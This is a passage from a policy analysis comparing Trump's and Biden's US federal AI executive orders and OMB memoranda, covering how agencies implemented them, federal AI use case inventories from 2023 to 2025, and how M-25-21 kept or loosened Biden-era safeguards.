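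Another part of section 4.2 did have a Trump precedent, though not in his AI orders. On 19 January 2021, his last full day in office, Trump signed EO 13984, which dealt with foreign cyberattacks and American cloud computing services. Biden used its definitions and extended its approach to AI by telling the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could assist cyberattacks.

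Biden also went much further on discrimination. Trump had told agencies to respect civil rights when using AI, but Biden made "advancing equity and civil rights" one of his eight guiding principles and gave agencies specific tasks. The attorney general had to report on AI in sentencing, bail, policing and prisons. The housing department had to explain how tenant-screening software could break fair housing law, and the Labor Department had to write guidance on AI in hiring by federal contractors. In section 2(d), Biden called for "rigorous regulation" and listed the Blueprint, NIST's framework and EO 14091 as earlier steps to build on, but he did not list either of Trump's AI orders.

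On labour, EO 13859 focused on training people to build and use AI. Biden kept some of that approach and told the National Science Foundation to support AI education through existing programmes. But he also said workers needed "a seat at the table", including through collective bargaining. He asked the Labor Department for ways to help people who lost their jobs to AI, and for guidance to employers on job quality and workplace surveillance. He wanted to make it easier for foreign AI experts to work in the United States, whereas Trump had given American citizens preference in AI fellowships and training.

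### Continuity or break?

Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology, criticised Trump's revocation of EO 14110 in January 2025. According to MeriTalk, she argued that agencies' work under the order was "largely in line with the priorities President Trump laid out" in his first term. She had good reason to stress the common ground, since she was defending the order to the administration that had just revoked it. Her claim fits the rules for government AI well, but not the provisions on labour or private developers. She also told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the order's work was complete "whether or not it's rescinded", because agencies had already written the reports it required.

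Brookings' *Five points of bipartisan agreement on how to regulate AI* likewise describes a sequence from Trump's principles for government AI to the Blueprint and then to M-24-10. The order is correct, but it does not show that each document was based on the one before.

Nik Marda, who worked in Biden's science office, said that the AI order Trump signed on 23 January 2025 departed from Trump's own 2020 order, which had named civil rights as an objective for federal AI (Route Fifty, *Trump signs AI executive order*, 2025). He was right, although Biden's specific requirements on discrimination went well beyond the 2020 text.

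Republicans saw EO 14110 as a clear break. In their 2024 platform, they promised to repeal it, arguing that it stifled innovation. Trump and his allies described Biden's approach as "radical leftwing ideas", according to RANE's *The Future of AI Regulation Under the West's New Leadership* (2025). RANE thought the order consisted largely of voluntary commitments on fairly narrow issues. RANE understated the order's range and its mandatory reporting for developers, but Biden did place few binding duties on companies.

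The two sides were mostly talking about different parts of Biden's order. When Trump signed his new order, his White House complained of "unnecessarily burdensome requirements for companies", and Biden's requirements for companies did go beyond anything in Trump's first-term AI orders. Givens and Marda were mainly defending the work of federal agencies, where Biden's requirements rested partly on an order Trump himself had signed.

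## How much was carried out, and what survived 2025?

Trump's two orders set deadlines for agencies, and many fell after he left office. Those in EO 13960 did because he signed it seven weeks before his term ended. Under EO 13859, agencies' plans were delayed because OMB was late issuing its memorandum to regulators. The memorandum was due in August 2019, and agencies then had 180 days to submit their plans, which would have made the plans due in February 2020, almost a year before Trump's term ended. OMB did not issue the memorandum until November 2020, which moved the deadline for the plans to May 2021.

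| Task | Source | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's standards plan | EO 13859 | 10 August 2019 | Delivered a day early |
| OMB's memorandum to regulators | EO 13859 | 10 August 2019 | Issued 17 November 2020 |
| Agencies' plans on regulating AI | M-21-06 | 17 May 2021 | Five agencies had published one by December 2022 |
| OMB's roadmap of planned guidance | EO 13960 | 1 June 2021 | Main guidance still missing in December 2023 |
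| OMB's guidance on agencies' use of AI | AI in Government Act | 23 September 2021 | Issued 28 March 2024 |
| Agencies' first public inventories | EO 13960 | Late November 2021 | Roughly half of agencies or more had none in December 2022 |

The inventory date is based on the assumption that the Chief Information Officers Council settled the format by its deadline of 1 February 2021. Trump's administration was 15 months late with its most important task under EO 13859, and Biden's was even later with the guidance that Congress had ordered.

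### What the percentages count

In *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (Stanford HAI, 2022), Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho looked for public evidence that each requirement in the two orders and the AI in Government Act had been carried out. They also searched more than 200 agencies for regulatory plans and inventories. They could verify fewer than 40 percent of the requirements. The true share may have been higher, since an agency can meet a requirement without publishing the result. But the public was supposed to see such plans and inventories, and 88 percent of the agencies examined had no plan identifying their powers over AI.

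Ho, who also sat on the National AI Advisory Committee, worked on a second study two years later. For *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025) searched the public records of 266 agencies as of October 2024 and interviewed some of the new Chief AI Officers. They found that 86 percent of covered agencies had published plans under Biden's M-24-10, up from 12 percent under EO 13859.

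These two figures count different things. The 12 percent is five of 40 agencies (Brookings gave the total as 41) and refers to plans for regulating AI outside the government. The 86 percent is 30 of 35 large agencies and refers to either a plan for managing the agency's own AI or a statement that it had none. All 24 of the biggest departments and agencies published one of these documents, but only six of the 11 other agencies with at least 1,000 employees did. Only 55 of all 266 agencies had published either one.

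The difference in timing, if anything, favors the older figure. The first study came out 19 months after the May 2021 deadline, while the second checked agencies only a few weeks after the M-24-10 deadline. Only 22 of the 35 large agencies met that later deadline.

The inventory is a better comparison for the 86 percent, because both concern an agency's own AI. The earlier record on inventories was poor, but not as bad as the 12 percent for regulatory plans. That figure was probably so low partly because the Biden White House lacked interest in M-21-06.

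Wang and colleagues also found that the new posts were less substantial than Biden's instructions suggest. Of the 35 large agencies, 33 had publicly named a Chief AI Officer. But 89 percent of the officers named across government already had another significant job, most often chief information officer, and only one agency had hired from outside government. About two-thirds of agencies made no specific request for AI money in their 2025 budgets. Those that did requested an average of $270,000 for the officer's operations, excluding the Department of Defense, which asked for $435 million.

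The plans also lacked detail in places. Of the 42 agencies that published one, 37 mentioned an internal body to oversee AI. Twenty-five said they were developing guidance on generative AI, which produces text, images or code, but only nine explained how their safeguards for it worked.

### The auditors' findings

In December 2023, GAO reported, much as the first Stanford study had, that agencies had not met all the requirements. It made dozens of recommendations to 19 agencies, according to Fox News. GAO also found that the White House science office had not told agencies which of them had to meet particular requirements, MeriTalk reported. This may help explain why so few agencies met them.

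GAO was much more positive in September 2024. It checked 13 management and staffing requirements in Biden's EO 14110, all due by March 2024, and found that the government had fully carried out every one. But these tasks fell to a handful of central bodies, such as OMB and the federal personnel office, which made them easier to complete than an inventory required of every agency. Still, Biden's White House pushed harder on its own order than either administration had on Trump's.

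### From 157 uses to 3,611

The AI use case inventory best shows what became of a Trump provision, because it has run under both presidents. In 2020, before any president had ordered an inventory, researchers counted AI uses for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work. They found 157 at 64 of 142 agencies.

*Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) gives later totals from OMB's consolidated files of 710 uses for 2023, 2,133 for 2024 and 3,611 for 2025. The increase from 2024 to 2025 was about 69 percent in these files, although news reports said the number had more than doubled.

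The totals are a rough guide to how much AI the government uses. In 2023, GAO counted about 1,200 current and planned uses at 20 agencies, far more than OMB's file for that year. Das and colleagues note that GAO also found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 inventories it reviewed. Some of the growth since then must come from better reporting.

The 2025 total also overstates current use because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) required agencies to list uses still in development and uses they had recently retired. But the guidance let agencies report 20 common tasks, such as summarizing reports or drafting documents with commercial software, on a separate form without listing each use. On that form, 37 of 45 agencies named Microsoft Copilot, so the 3,611 entries leave out what may be the most widespread AI in government.

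### What Trump revoked in January 2025

When Trump revoked EO 14110 on his first day back in office, he left both of his own AI orders in force. His administration has since relied on EO 13960 repeatedly. There is less evidence that EO 13859 is still in use, but GAO still treated it as a source of current requirements in September 2025.

Revoking Biden's order did not undo what agencies had already done under it. Three days later, in the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), Trump told his advisers to review every action agencies had taken under EO 14110 and identify any that stood in the way of American dominance in AI. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, as appropriate. Trump gave a separate instruction for Biden's two OMB memoranda on government AI, M-24-10 and M-24-18, which OMB had 60 days to revise "as necessary".

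Trump could hardly have abolished M-24-10 without replacing it, because the AI in Government Act requires OMB to keep such guidance in place. No statute required Biden's reporting duty for AI developers, and it lapsed with his order.

### What M-25-21 kept

Russell Vought, who had signed M-21-06 in 2020, was back as OMB's director. On 3 April 2025, ten days late, he replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The tone is very different, with Vought telling agencies to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements" and to buy American AI, but M-25-21 keeps much of the earlier memorandum's system for governing agencies' use of AI.

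Each agency must still have a Chief AI Officer. In large agencies, the officer must hold the same senior rank as before, and a board chaired at deputy secretary level still oversees AI. Agencies must still publish AI inventories, apply minimum risk-management practices to their most consequential AI, and stop using that AI if they can't comply. Chief AI Officers can still waive a practice on the same two grounds as before, with a public summary.

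Vought also cited EO 13960 throughout the memorandum. He told agency heads to appoint their AI officers and boards consistent with the order, and to ensure that their use of AI was trustworthy "in accordance with Executive Order 13960". He asked agencies to align their internal policies with it. The memorandum's legal basis is the AI in Government Act, so it relies on the order more for policy than for legal authority. But in its instructions for the 2025 inventory, OMB named EO 13960 as one of three sources of the duty to report, alongside the Advancing American AI Act and M-25-21.

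M-21-06 also came back into use. In a footnote, Vought told agencies to consult it for guidance on regulating AI outside the government. He could revive the memorandum with one sentence because Biden had ignored it but not rescinded it.

### What M-25-21 dropped or loosened

Vought merged Biden's two categories, rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI, into one called "high-impact" AI. The new definition covers much the same effects, but the practices attached to it are lighter, mostly on discrimination and individual rights:

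- Agencies no longer have to test whether a system performs significantly worse for some demographic groups. They must describe any relevant data on legally protected groups and any plans to reduce harms such as unlawful discrimination.
- The duty to notify people of adverse decisions is gone, and so is the general option to opt out. Human review and appeals remain, "when appropriate".
- Consultation with affected communities has become a chance for users and the public to give feedback, again where appropriate.
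- Limited pilot programmes are exempt if the Chief AI Officer certifies them.
- Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the practices, 16 months after Biden's deadline.

Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) adds that the new memos' list of uses presumed to be high-impact leaves out two uses that were on Biden's list, one involving election infrastructure and the other copying a person's likeness without consent.

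Oddly, M-25-21 drops M-24-10's rule that the benefits of such AI must meaningfully outweigh its risks. EO 13960, which Vought cites often, sets a similar test, so on this point Biden's memorandum was closer to Trump's order than Trump's memorandum is.

### Later uses of EO 13960

In July 2025, Trump signed EO 14319, describing it as building on EO 13960. It requires agencies to buy only large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) that prioritize accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. OMB had 120 days to write guidance, and agencies then had 90 days to adopt procedures. EO 13960 already called for accurate and reliable AI, but ideological neutrality is not among its nine principles, so Trump, like Biden, was using the 2020 order as a foundation for something new.

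The order is also still one of the authorities for the inventories. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026) describes OMB's published 2025 inventory as compiled under EO 13960, the Advancing American AI Act and M-25-21.

### The same systems under new rules

The change from M-24-10 to M-25-21 made it possible to see how agencies treated a system when the rules changed. Tracing systems from year to year is hard because the inventories have no lasting identifiers and agencies often rename systems. Das and colleagues first matched entries with identical identifiers or titles. They then used software to score how similar the remaining titles, descriptions and offices were, and checked the most likely pairs by hand. This gave them 1,332 matches between 2024 and 2025. They compared answers only where the rules required one in both years, so that they wouldn't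 mistake a question OMB had dropped for an agency's failure to answer.

In 2024, agencies labelled 272 of the matched uses as rights-impacting or safety-impacting. In 2025, they put 228 of these (84 percent) in the high-impact category and left out the other 44. Agencies must report on impact assessments, monitoring and appeals only for high-impact uses, so they don't have to do so for these 44.

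Agencies put 16 of the 44 in a category for uses that OMB presumes are high-impact but the agency does not consider high-impact. That category requires a written justification. They moved the other 28 straight to "not high-impact", which requires no justification, and gave no reason for 18 of them.

The written justifications were often not much better. The Department of Justice justified all 32 of its entries in the presumed category with the same sentence, which only restated the definition. It also had two entries for PATTERN, a tool that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending. One of its offices called the tool high-impact, but the Bureau of Prisons did not.

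None of this proves that agencies were dodging the rules. Some uses may have changed, and some 2024 labels may have been too cautious. The analysis used only what agencies published, and its matching could have missed renamed systems. An 84 percent carry-over rate is fairly high for a change of administration, but the public can't tell whether there were good reasons why the other 16 percent did not carry over.

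OMB also changed the inventory questions, which numbered 10 in 2023, 62 in 2024 and 36 in 2025. It added one on training for the people who operate high-impact AI, and agencies reported established training for only 18 percent of the entries where an answer was required. OMB removed a question on whether a system could act without direct human involvement, even though human oversight is still a minimum practice under M-25-21.

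### Is this continuity?

Brookings argued in May 2025 that the similarities between the Biden and Trump memoranda were more striking than the differences. It described M-25-21 as building on the principles in EO 13960, then Biden's order and the first binding safeguards in M-24-10, and concluded that OMB chose to reinforce this structure rather than dismantle it. One result, it said, was that agencies' spending on AI staff and oversight would keep its value from one president to the next.

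The inventories are weak support for this argument because Congress required them regardless of who was president. Chief AI Officers and the minimum practices are much better support. The statutes require OMB to give guidance on responsibilities and discrimination, but they don't require that post or an order to shut down AI that fails the practices. Trump's OMB kept both, though it could have dropped them.

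The best reply is that the text of the policy survived better than the practice. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that M-25-21 resembles Biden's guidance, but argues that it leaves more to each agency, which makes consistent implementation harder. Brookings wrote 11 months before agencies had to document the new practices, so it could compare only the texts. The unexplained reclassifications and the two verdicts on PATTERN are the kind of inconsistency the Federation warned about, although inventories were inconsistent under Biden too.

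The Department of Veterans Affairs' record offers some support for both sides. In the 2025 inventory, agencies left the question about potential impacts blank for 102 of their deployed high-impact AI uses, 94 of them at Veterans Affairs. After the April 2026 deadline, the department filled in its risk-management answers for most of its uses and moved the rest into categories that didn't require any.
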